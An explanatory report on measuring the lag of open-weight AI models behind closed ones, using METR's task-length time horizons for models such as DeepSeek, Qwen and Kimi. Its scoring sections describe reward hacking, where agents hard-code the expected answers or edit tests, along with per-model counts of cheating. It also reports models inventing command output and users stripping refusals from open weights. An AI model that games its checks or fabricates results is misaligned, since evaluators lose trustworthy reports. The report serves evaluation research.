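# Measuring How Far Open-Weight AI Models Trail Closed Ones by the Length of Tasks Their Agents Complete

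## What is being compared, and why in months

Some AI developers let anyone download the models they train. Others keep theirs on their own machines and sell access. The downloadable models have mostly been weaker, and researchers often express the gap as the number of months since the best closed model performed about as well as the best downloadable model does today. That number depends on the test. Most tests consist of questions with known answers. A newer kind gives an AI jobs to do on a computer and measures the length of the jobs it can finish by how long they would take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the best-known measure of this kind in 2025.

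### Open-weight and closed models

A trained language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by training. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A *closed model* is available only through its developer's service or hosts the developer has licensed. Customers send text to a data centre and get text back, but they never receive the weights.

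The open-weight models that come up most often are DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The main closed families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. A company can release both kinds, as OpenAI and Alibaba do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists one large Qwen3 model as open weights but Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as "API access", which means that outside programs can send requests to the models but nobody can copy them.

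"Open-weight" is also a weaker claim than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the standard definition of open-source AI and found that none included the training-data information the definition requires. Some licences also restrict what users may do with the weights. These restrictions matter little for measuring a delay, since the model runs whether or not users respect the licence.

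The date the weights are released matters much more. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but did not release its weights until November 4. Until then, whatever Moonshot had promised, it was in practice a closed model.

The other side of the comparison is the *closed frontier*, the best score that any publicly released closed model has reached by a given date. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026, the model went straight to the top of a prominent ranking, but it did not yet count towards the closed frontier because Google had not released it. The closed frontier also excludes models that developers never submit to outside tests.

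*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. As of December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the released closed models with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, and Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had come out two days earlier, led the American open-weight models with 323. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) notes that Epoch AI's index of general capability puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beside Fable 5.2 at the top.

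### What a delay tells people that a score does not

While only closed models have a given ability, their developers decide who can use it. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor accounts for misuse, ban customers, or withdraw the model. Once the weights of a comparable model are on the internet, nobody can recall them, and users can remove its refusals. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that users can do this to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with little loss of capability. Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but that has no bearing on whether the technical claim is true.

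Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects this research, lists the speed at which frontier abilities become widely accessible among the things it tracks. A lag in months approximates how long an ability stays behind a provider's access controls before anyone can download it, and therefore how long software makers and governments have to prepare.

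Many people want the lag to be shorter. In his introduction to the Mozilla report, Raffi Krikorian, the company's technology chief, describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. For users like these, the lag is how long they must wait to own a given ability instead of renting it.

Both the start and the end of the measured gap are approximate. As Raschka points out, a developer may have had the ability in a private model for months before selling it, so the count may start too late. At the other end, a downloadable model is only useful to someone with the hardware to run it. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so Epoch AI separately tracks how long models that fit on a consumer graphics card take to catch up.

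A gap in points can't measure how far behind open-weight models are, because it can shrink while the lag in time stays the same. Suppose the best closed models climb from 40% to 60% on a test in half a year and later, with few unsolved questions left, from 94% to 96% in another half year. An open-weight model that is always six months behind trails by 20 points at the end of the first period and by 2 at the end of the second. Someone who looked only at points would wrongly conclude that open-weight models had nearly caught up. Similarly, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every past model on one set of benchmarks because each benchmark is a product of its era.

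Real indices have the same problem. On September 1, 2026, by Mozilla's count, the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and by 5 on Epoch AI's index. A reader who doesn't know the scales can't interpret either number. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4 of its index with version 5, in which 60% of the test uses private questions or withheld answers, and the gap between the same models went from 3 points to 12. (The 3-point and 12-point gaps both treat Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, a week before its weights came out.)

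Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares measuring AI capability to measuring temperature. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer. No scale for AI capability has this property, so nobody can say whether going from 50 to 55 on a benchmark is as large an improvement as going from 80 to 85.

A lag in months avoids the difficulty because, in its simplest form, it requires only the models' ranking by score and their release dates. One finds the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model and counts the time between the two releases. The result is the same whether the current closed leader is 2 points ahead or 20. Months also mean the same thing on every test, unlike points. Epoch AI has described the same average gap as 8 points on its index and as four months, and only the figure in months can be compared with a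 result from another benchmark.

Measuring the lag in months also has weaknesses. The lag still depends on how a test ranks the models, which can change: the new version of the Artificial Analysis index moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from fourth place to ninth. Four months is also a larger difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast than when it is moving slowly. The lag also depends on the day it is calculated. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 64 days to 93 between the release of its weights and December 3 simply because 29 days had passed. Finally, the lag measures how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now matched. It predicts when open-weight models will match today's frontier only if both sides keep their current pace.

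### A question and a job

A *static question-answering benchmark* is a fixed list of questions that a model answers without acting in any environment. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a standard example. The real questions need graduate-level knowledge, but an easier, invented one shows the form:

> A rigid, sealed flask holds nitrogen, hydrogen and ammonia at equilibrium. Someone adds argon without changing the temperature. Treating the gases as ideal, what happens to the amount of ammonia? (A) It rises. (B) It falls. (C) It stays the same. (D) It falls and then recovers.

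Epoch AI instructs the model to think step by step and to end with a line containing the word "ANSWER" and a letter. A program compares the letter with the key (here C), and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. The model may write pages of reasoning before answering, but it cannot look anything up or try anything out, so it gets no outside feedback that could reveal an early mistake.

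The second kind of test needs an *agent*, a model that repeatedly issues a command, sees the result, and decides on the next command until it submits its work or reaches its usage limit. A model on its own only produces text, so it needs software, called a *scaffold*, to give it tools and run this loop. Claude Code and Codex are scaffolds for programming, and METR has used both, along with simpler ones from research.

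In one of METR's tasks, the agent must make a slow Python program much faster by moving the heavy computation onto a graphics processor, which takes a human specialist about eight hours. An agent might read and time the code, rewrite the slowest part, find that the new version crashes, repair it, and then discover that it runs quickly but gives slightly different results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of published measurements, describes the typical task of several hours as debugging of this sort, in which each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

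An automatic check of the finished work determines whether the agent has succeeded. An agent can therefore pass after making ten mistakes if it repairs them all, but it can fail because of a single mistake it overlooks.

### What a time horizon is

An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person with little prior context needs to complete it. METR estimates the time horizon from the agent's successes and failures on a *task suite*, a fixed set of tasks ranging from very short to many hours long.

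METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The minutes describe a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. They are not how long the AI can run unattended, though many people read them that way. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so o3 might have finished a 110-minute task in a fraction of that time. An agent could also spend eight hours renaming files without showing anything about its time horizon.

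METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI could take over or how likely a disaster is. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and no colleagues to consult. Even so, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists have cited the chart as proof that machines able to do most skilled human work are close, and others have cited it as proof of approaching catastrophe.

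### Whether the two kinds of test agree

Both kinds of test rank open-weight and closed models, and combining either ranking with release dates gives a lag in months. Are the two lags the same, and if not, which difference between the tests causes the discrepancy?

Task length is the obvious possible reason for the lag in time horizons to differ from the lag on multiple-choice tests. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing together a long series of actions than with the skill or knowledge that any single step requires. If that weakness is worse in open-weight models, a multiple-choice test would miss most of it, and the lag in time horizons would be longer than the lag on the test.

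But GPQA Diamond and METR's suite differ in several ways. GPQA covers natural science, while METR's tasks mostly involve software. Anyone can obtain GPQA's questions, and a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident, whereas METR keeps many of its tasks private. An agent's result also depends on its scaffold, and a poor choice could hold one model back more than another. These differences need not all affect the measured lag in the same direction. Pearl also reported a different explanation for the poor showing of Chinese models, which the physicist Stephen Hsu offered after the October change to the Artificial Analysis index. Based on his conversations with Chinese laboratories, Hsu believed that they had not made mathematics and science a priority. If he is right, a science test could show the longer lag for reasons unrelated to task length.

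## How a time horizon is calculated

METR calculates a time horizon from how long people take to do each task in a suite and how often an AI agent succeeds at the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time, then finds the task length at which the predicted rate is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, introduced this method. METR has since enlarged the suite and corrected part of the statistics, but the main steps are the same.

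### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues took 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning and take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, each eight hours long. The other 66 came from Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) and are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote SWAA because it needed easier tasks to place the early models on the scale; GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored zero on all the longer tasks.

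| Human task time | Collection | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | SWAA | Pick out the shell script from "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md" |
| 1 minute | HCAST | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | HCAST | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | HCAST | Infer from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a Python script that does it |
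| 8 hours | RE-Bench | Restore a language model after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the numbers that represent each word |

Each HCAST task comes with instructions, any files the agent needs, and a program that scores the result. METR calls this first suite TH1. Its successor, TH1.1, has 228 tasks, and an update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

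### Timing people

For HCAST, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful human attempts. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so if one contractor needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The ordinary average would be two and a half hours. Times for the same task vary widely, and one very slow contractor would pull up an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI performance better. In a January post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated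 that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

SWAA needed more exact timing, because the usual environment can add tens of seconds to every attempt. METR's own staff did these tasks on a web page whose clock stopped as soon as they chose an answer. For RE-Bench, METR fixed the time at eight hours, asked people for the best result they could achieve, and averaged the scores of those who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent passes if it reaches that average.

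Leaving out failed attempts makes a large difference, since only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR left them out because some contractors lacked the right expertise and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom. The pay scheme also made it sensible to abandon a hard task and start another. But someone who gives up after six hours still provides evidence that the task is long. If only the fastest people finish, the recorded length is too short, and so are the time horizons METR calculates from it. ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failures into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the horizons rose by 28–47%.

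Some tasks have no usable human time, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. It did this for 21 tasks in the original suite and, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), for 29% of TH1.1. Measured and estimated times are both imprecise. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR concluded that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four.

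The contractors are also new to each problem. To measure the effect of this, Kwa and colleagues gave a few real tasks from METR's own code to both contractors and the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer five minutes to fix and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and much lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour time horizon therefore means two hours of work for a competent person new to the code, which an experienced employee might finish in under half an hour.

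### Running the agent and checking its work

Before a full test, METR tries each model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix problems that make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. This is part of *elicitation*, the work of adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a model performs as well as it can. In the original study, METR's engineers spent two to three weeks each on OpenAI's o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models. Some models may therefore be more capable than the tests showed, so Kwa and colleagues describe their results as a reasonable lower bound.

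The agent then attempts every task several times, because it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. METR now uses six per task, or roughly 1,000 per model. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Where the scoring program awards partial marks, METR counts any score below a set threshold as a failure. For HCAST, the threshold is the score that the contractors were trying to reach.

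When scoring is automatic, an agent may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. For example, it can write code that returns the answers the tests expect without computing them, or edit the tests. METR calls this a *reward hack*. METR uses language models and keywords to search the records of the runs for reward hacks, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

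In June 2025, METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models and had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, rate their runs from 0 to 10 for cheating. METR scored the runs it filtered out this way zero. Staff read the runs rated 8 or higher and found between 2 and 15 attempts to cheat per model, out of 1,048 runs each. None of these attempts had earned full marks. Cheating this rare could hardly have changed the time horizons, even if METR missed a few cases.

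### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for every task and a success rate for the agent on every task. It connects them with this equation:

> success probability = sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the human task time, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number *x* into a probability between 0 and 1. METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside the sigmoid is zero. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

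The slope *β* determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. An agent with a large *β* completes nearly every task shorter than its time horizon and almost none that are longer, while an agent with a small *β* fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, every doubling of length changes the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

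Exam designers use similar equations to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of each question at the same time. METR instead bases each task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so it can calculate one agent's time horizon without other agents' results. Adding a new open-weight model to the chart therefore doesn't change the time horizons of the closed models already on it.

A computer finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed results most probable. It does so by maximising this sum over all the tasks:

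> sum of w × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

For each task, *S* is the share of runs that succeeded, *p* is the success probability from the curve, and *w* is a weight that keeps groups of similar tasks from dominating. METR sorts tasks into families, such as crosswords of different sizes, and gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√n. Nine crosswords would each have a weight of 1/3, so together they would count as three tasks.

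Failures on very easy tasks have a large influence on this sum. If the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success and the agent fails, the loss is about ten times as large as for a failure on a task with a 50% chance. Making the whole curve flatter reduces this loss but also changes where the curve crosses 50%. METR demonstrated this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve no longer had to be so flat.

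Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of task length has the same effect on difficulty. They fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR tested in June 2025 have horizons in this range, so even a large ratio between two of their horizons may reflect a small difference in ability. The way METR times people may be part of the cause. In a sample of recordings, contractors on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit, which adds minutes without making the problem harder.

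METR estimates the uncertainty in a time horizon with a *bootstrap*, which imitates testing the agent on many slightly different suites. A computer draws task families at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed. It does the same with the tasks in each chosen family and the runs of each chosen task, then recalculates the weights and fits a new curve. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting time horizons is the confidence interval, which for o3 in June 2025 ran from 46 to 169 minutes.

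The bootstrap draws whole families of tasks because an agent that solves one crossword will probably solve others, and treating them as unrelated would make the interval too narrow. The interval doesn't account for error in the human task times, which the bootstrap treats as exact.

### From 50% to 80%

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which it calculates from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the sigmoid equals 0.8 when the expression inside it equals ln 4, or about 1.39. If *t₈₀* is the 80% horizon and the logarithms are in base 2, then

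> β × (log₂ h − log₂ t₈₀) = ln 4
>
> log₂ h − log₂ t₈₀ = ln 4 / β

A difference of one between base-2 logarithms is one doubling, so the 80% horizon lies ln 4 / β doublings below the 50% horizon.

In METR's June 2025 data, o3 had a 50% horizon of 92.2 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20.4 minutes. (The founding paper's figure of 110 minutes comes from a revised version.) The 50% horizon is 4.52 times the 80% horizon, which is 2.18 doublings. Dividing 1.39, the log-odds of 80% success, by 2.18 gives a slope of about 0.64. With natural logarithms, which METR used in its March 2026 analysis, the same curve has a slope of 0.92.

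A slope of 0.64 means that each doubling of task length multiplies o3's odds of success by about 0.53. The curve gives o3 a 65% chance on a task of 46 minutes, 50% at 92 minutes, 35% at about three hours and 18% at eight hours. These are averages, and success rates on particular tasks can be far from them. For example, Kwa and colleagues report an average success rate of 40% for o3 on RE-Bench, where every task counts as eight hours.

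The slope for o3 is also slightly too low. Until March 2026, METR's software penalized large values of *β*, which made every curve a little flatter than the data justified. METR has since removed the penalty, which it considers a mistake.

Because slopes differ, a model can have a much longer 50% horizon than another without having a longer 80% horizon. In the June 2025 data, o4-mini had a 50% horizon of 78 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 54, but both had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR warns that the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent measurement, so these figures don't necessarily show that Claude was more consistent. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, and an agent that gets better at very hard tasks may end up with a lower 80% horizon.

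There is also some evidence against giving each model its own slope. METR compared several types of curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the missing results. A single slope for all models predicted them best, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it did better than separate slopes. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two horizons always rank models in the same order.

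### What a 50% success rate means

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent always completes half of the tasks of a given length and never completes the other half, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR found a mixture of the two in the results of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

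Running the agent again can help with tasks on which its results vary, provided someone can recognise a correct result, but it won't help with tasks at which the agent always fails. The tasks at which GPT-5 always succeeded show that an agent can be dependable on some work near its time horizon, though you can't tell which work from the time horizon alone.

Even an 80% success rate is too low for many purposes. Some jobs are only worth handing to an agent if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR nevertheless does not report a 99% time horizon. The equation gives 37 seconds for o3, but the longest SWAA tasks in the original suite take 30 seconds and the shortest HCAST tasks take a minute, so this figure falls in a range where METR has no tasks.

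METR estimates that filling such gaps would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time, and almost none could contain errors. If 2% of them were broken, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

### Which work the result covers

The calculation works for any collection of tasks with known human times, but the result applies only to similar work. METR's tasks focus on software, and they also differ from ordinary jobs in ways that probably make them easier for agents. The task environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. A single mistake rarely causes failure, whereas one blunder can lose a chess game. Because a program has to judge the result, METR can't include much work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

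Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of these differences by listing 16 features that make work "messy", such as a limited resource, an unfamiliar situation or unclear rules for success, and counting how many applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task. The tasks averaged 3.2 features and none had more than 8, while they thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points. METR later found that the success rate is also substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

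Time horizons depend even more on the subject of the tasks. When METR applied the same method to other fields, it found fairly similar time horizons in mathematics. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on it.

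## What METR found for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and gpt-oss

METR has published time horizons for eight open-weight models on TH1, its original task suite. They range from about two minutes for Qwen2-72B, which Alibaba released in June 2024, to 58 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025.

| Model | Release date | 50% horizon on TH1, in minutes | 80% horizon on TH1, in minutes |
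|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 7, 2024 | 2.2 (0.7–4.7) | 0.4 (0.1–1.0) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 19, 2024 | 5.2 (2.2–10.8) | 0.9 (0.3–2.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 26, 2024 | 18.5 (8.8–34.7) | 3.9 (1.5–8.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 26.9 (13.7–50.6) | 4.3 (1.7–10.2) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 24, 2025 | 23.1 (11.0–41.8) | 5.3 (2.3–10.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | 31.2 (13.0–63.9) | 3.8 (1.1–11.5) |
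| gpt-oss-120b | August 5, 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | 58 | 12 |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals from data METR published in June 2025, before the last two models came out. METR has since recalculated its TH1 results, but they changed little. R1-0528 went from 31 minutes to 32, and o3 from 92 to 94. The release date of gpt-oss-120b comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

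The clearest jump is from Qwen2.5-72B to DeepSeek-V3, which came out three months later and has a horizon 3.6 times as long. Progress among the four DeepSeek models is less clear. Their 50% horizons range from 18 to 31 minutes, but the intervals overlap almost completely, and the average score on the suite rose only from 0.47 for V3 to 0.54 for R1-0528.

V3-0324 has the longest 80% horizon of the DeepSeek models, although both R1 models have longer 50% horizons. R1-0528's success rate falls especially slowly as tasks get longer. Its 50% horizon is 8.3 times as long as its 80% horizon, compared with 4.4 times for V3-0324 and 3.6 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the difference is real, R1-0528 could do some fairly long tasks but also failed many short ones. The difference may be noise, since the interval for R1-0528's 80% horizon runs from 1 to 11 minutes.

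DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the closed frontier. When DeepSeek released it, OpenAI's o1 had the longest horizon of any public closed model, at 39 minutes, and R1 reached 69% of that. Four months later, R1-0528 reached only 34% of o3's horizon. Kimi K2 Thinking reached 42% of GPT-5's horizon, which METR had measured at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

### The June 2025 tests

Six of the eight scores come from a single set of tests. METR ran each DeepSeek and Qwen model eight times on 131 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, and also used the very short SWAA tasks. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host the models.

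METR ran all six models in Triframe, one of its own scaffolds, with slight modifications for each. Triframe makes a model consider several options before it acts. In the version METR had used for DeepSeek earlier that year, the model first wrote a plan. It then proposed three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and scored each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2. The scaffold ran the command with the highest average score, showed the model the result, and repeated the process.

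METR set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to 0 for the two V3 models, 0.6 for the two R1 models and 0.7 for the two Qwen models. At temperature 0, a model nearly always picks the most likely token, so V3's three proposals may often have been nearly the same command, leaving Triframe little to choose from.

The R1 models could use up to 8 million tokens per run and the others up to 2 million. R1 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers and so uses more tokens for the same work. METR spent about one working day on elicitation for each model, less than it had spent on some earlier ones.

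METR found 15 cheating attempts by R1-0528, 10 by V3, 6 by V3-0324, 3 by Qwen2-72B, and 2 each by R1 and Qwen2.5-72B. None of them had earned full marks, so scoring them as failures barely lowered these models' results.

The same rule can greatly shorten a closed model's measured horizon. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it examined 385 runs and found 14 in which the agent had cheated. METR counted the successful cheats as failures and published a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. Counting them as successes would have raised it to about 3 hours and 50 minutes. In this case, strict scoring made the gap between closed and open-weight models look smaller.

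### Two earlier reports with longer horizons

METR had already tested two of the DeepSeek models and estimated longer horizons for both. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, from February 2025, put V3 at about 30 minutes, and its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, from March, put R1 at about 35.

| | February 2025 | March 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 83 | 76 | 131, plus SWAA |
| Shortest tasks | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | A few seconds |
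| Token limit per run | 2 million (V3) | 8 million (R1) | 2 million (V3), 8 million (R1) |
| V3's 50% horizon | Just over 30 minutes | Just under 33 minutes | 18.5 minutes |
| R1's 50% horizon | Not yet tested | Just over 35 minutes | 26.9 minutes |

Horizons fell between March and June because METR changed its tests, not because the models got worse. The early suites had no tasks shorter than five minutes, so they gave little information about how often these models fail at very easy work. METR also changed the temperature, which had been 1 for R1 in March. The reports don't separate the effects of these two changes, so horizons from the early reports can't go on the same chart as those from June.

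METR's comparisons with closed models changed less than its horizon estimates did. In February, METR judged V3 to be level with the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in June the two had horizons of 18.5 and 18.2 minutes. R1 was slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview in both March and June. The exception is the comparison between R1 and the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR described R1 as much worse in March, but in June their horizons were 27 and 29 minutes.

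In DeepSeek's own figures, R1 is far ahead of V3 on competitive programming, by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces. METR therefore expected R1 to have a much longer horizon, and was surprised when its early tests found it only two or three minutes longer. R1 also had only a small lead on two benchmarks closer to everyday software work, 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3 on Aider Polyglot. The June results were less surprising, with R1's horizon 46% longer than V3's, though the intervals still overlapped.

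METR also checked whether V3 had memorised the answers to GPQA Diamond, the science test. It had o1 reword the questions, and it obtained 18 more that GPQA's creators had never made public. V3 scored about the same on the reworded questions and about 10% better on the unpublished ones, so memorisation probably does not explain its score. On all three sets of questions, V3 was comparable to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the agent tasks, it only matched the June 2024 version, so V3 was further behind on long tasks than on science questions.

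The DeepSeek models did even worse on the research problems in RE-Bench. METR tested them separately on six of these problems, using a different scaffold and taking the best of many 30-minute attempts. V3 and R1 each did about as well with a total of 16 hours per problem as o1 did with one hour. METR did little elicitation for this test and had no separate practice tasks for trying out changes.

### Outside hosts

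To protect its private tasks, METR needs a host with *zero data retention*, meaning the host keeps no copy of what customers send. For open-weight models, the host must also run the model reliably and correctly. METR tested V3 and R1 on outside companies' machines in the two early reports, and it used the host Novita AI for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Outside hosting can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Each host runs the weights with its own software. If that software formats conversations slightly wrong or mishandles tool requests, the model may still write fluently but make more mistakes. Evaluators can compare several hosts, but a small loss of quality is hard to detect and even harder to rule out.

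Unstable hosts caused about 3% of R1's runs in March to exceed their time limit, and METR left those runs out. Qwen2.5-72B's host was too unreliable for METR to try a larger token budget. Such failures don't necessarily lower the score, because METR excludes runs that end in a server error. METR warns that excluding them could even raise a score, since a careless agent may cause the error itself, and the run would otherwise have counted as a failure.

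Developers train many models to request tools in a fixed format, known as function calling. DeepSeek had not explained how its own service handled function calls for V3, so METR could not be sure of reproducing them on another company's machines. It told V3 to write its commands as blocks of code instead, and thought the model might have written better commands through DeepSeek's own service. METR used the same workaround for R1, which had no built-in function calling at the time and would have needed it on any host.

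The two horizons of Kimi K2 Thinking can be used to estimate how much a hidden fault could matter. They imply that the model's log-odds of success fall by about 0.61 with each doubling of task length. Suppose that the fault reduced its odds of success by the same factor at every length. If the model would have succeeded at 55% of 58-minute tasks on a perfect host, instead of 50%, its true horizon would be about 73 minutes. If it would have succeeded at 60%, the horizon would be about 92 minutes. To match the 2 hours and 42 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR added to its chart on the same day, Kimi would need a success rate of 71% on these tasks without the fault. A fault that large should be noticeable in the records of the runs, but one that lowered the success rate by five percentage points could easily escape notice.

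A fault that mostly causes failures on easy tasks could have a different effect. METR found in an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 that correcting such failures can *shorten* the 50% horizon. The effect of a bad host would then appear first in the 80% horizon.

Closed models can have serving faults too. While METR was testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR was using and that METR should ideally repeat its tests, which it did. OpenAI could give this warning because it runs its own model and was in touch with METR. According to METR's *Evaluation reports*, METR carried out nearly all its evaluations of closed models in partnership with the developer, but the three DeepSeek and Qwen evaluations had no company involvement. If a host had served DeepSeek-V3 incorrectly, DeepSeek would probably not have known to warn METR.

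### Short elicitation

Both early DeepSeek reports suggest that elicitation affected the models' results. METR first ran V3 in Modular, a simple scaffold that worked well for most leading models, and got poor results. V3 improved significantly when METR switched to Triframe. R1 improved noticeably on the practice tasks in less than a week of adjustments. METR did not publish how many minutes either gain added to the model's time horizon, but it concluded that both models were sensitive to their setup and that more work might have raised their scores further.

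The failures METR describes help explain the sensitivity. V3 often kept repeating the same action, invented output for commands that had none, and made errors as basic as misjudging which of two decimal numbers was larger. It behaved more like a chatbot than an agent. R1 sometimes made up the result of a command it had never run, or sent several commands when the instructions asked for one. It was also bad at recovering from its own mistakes, and kept trying to repair broken code when it would have done better to start over.

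Better prompts might prevent some of these failures, but METR suspected that the models lacked training as agents. That weakness belongs in the score, since anyone who downloads the model gets it too. But they can also train the model further, and METR was undecided about how much this would help. The V3 report's summary says that much more elicitation, including such training, probably wouldn't change the results significantly, but the report later says that basic training for agency could significantly improve the model.

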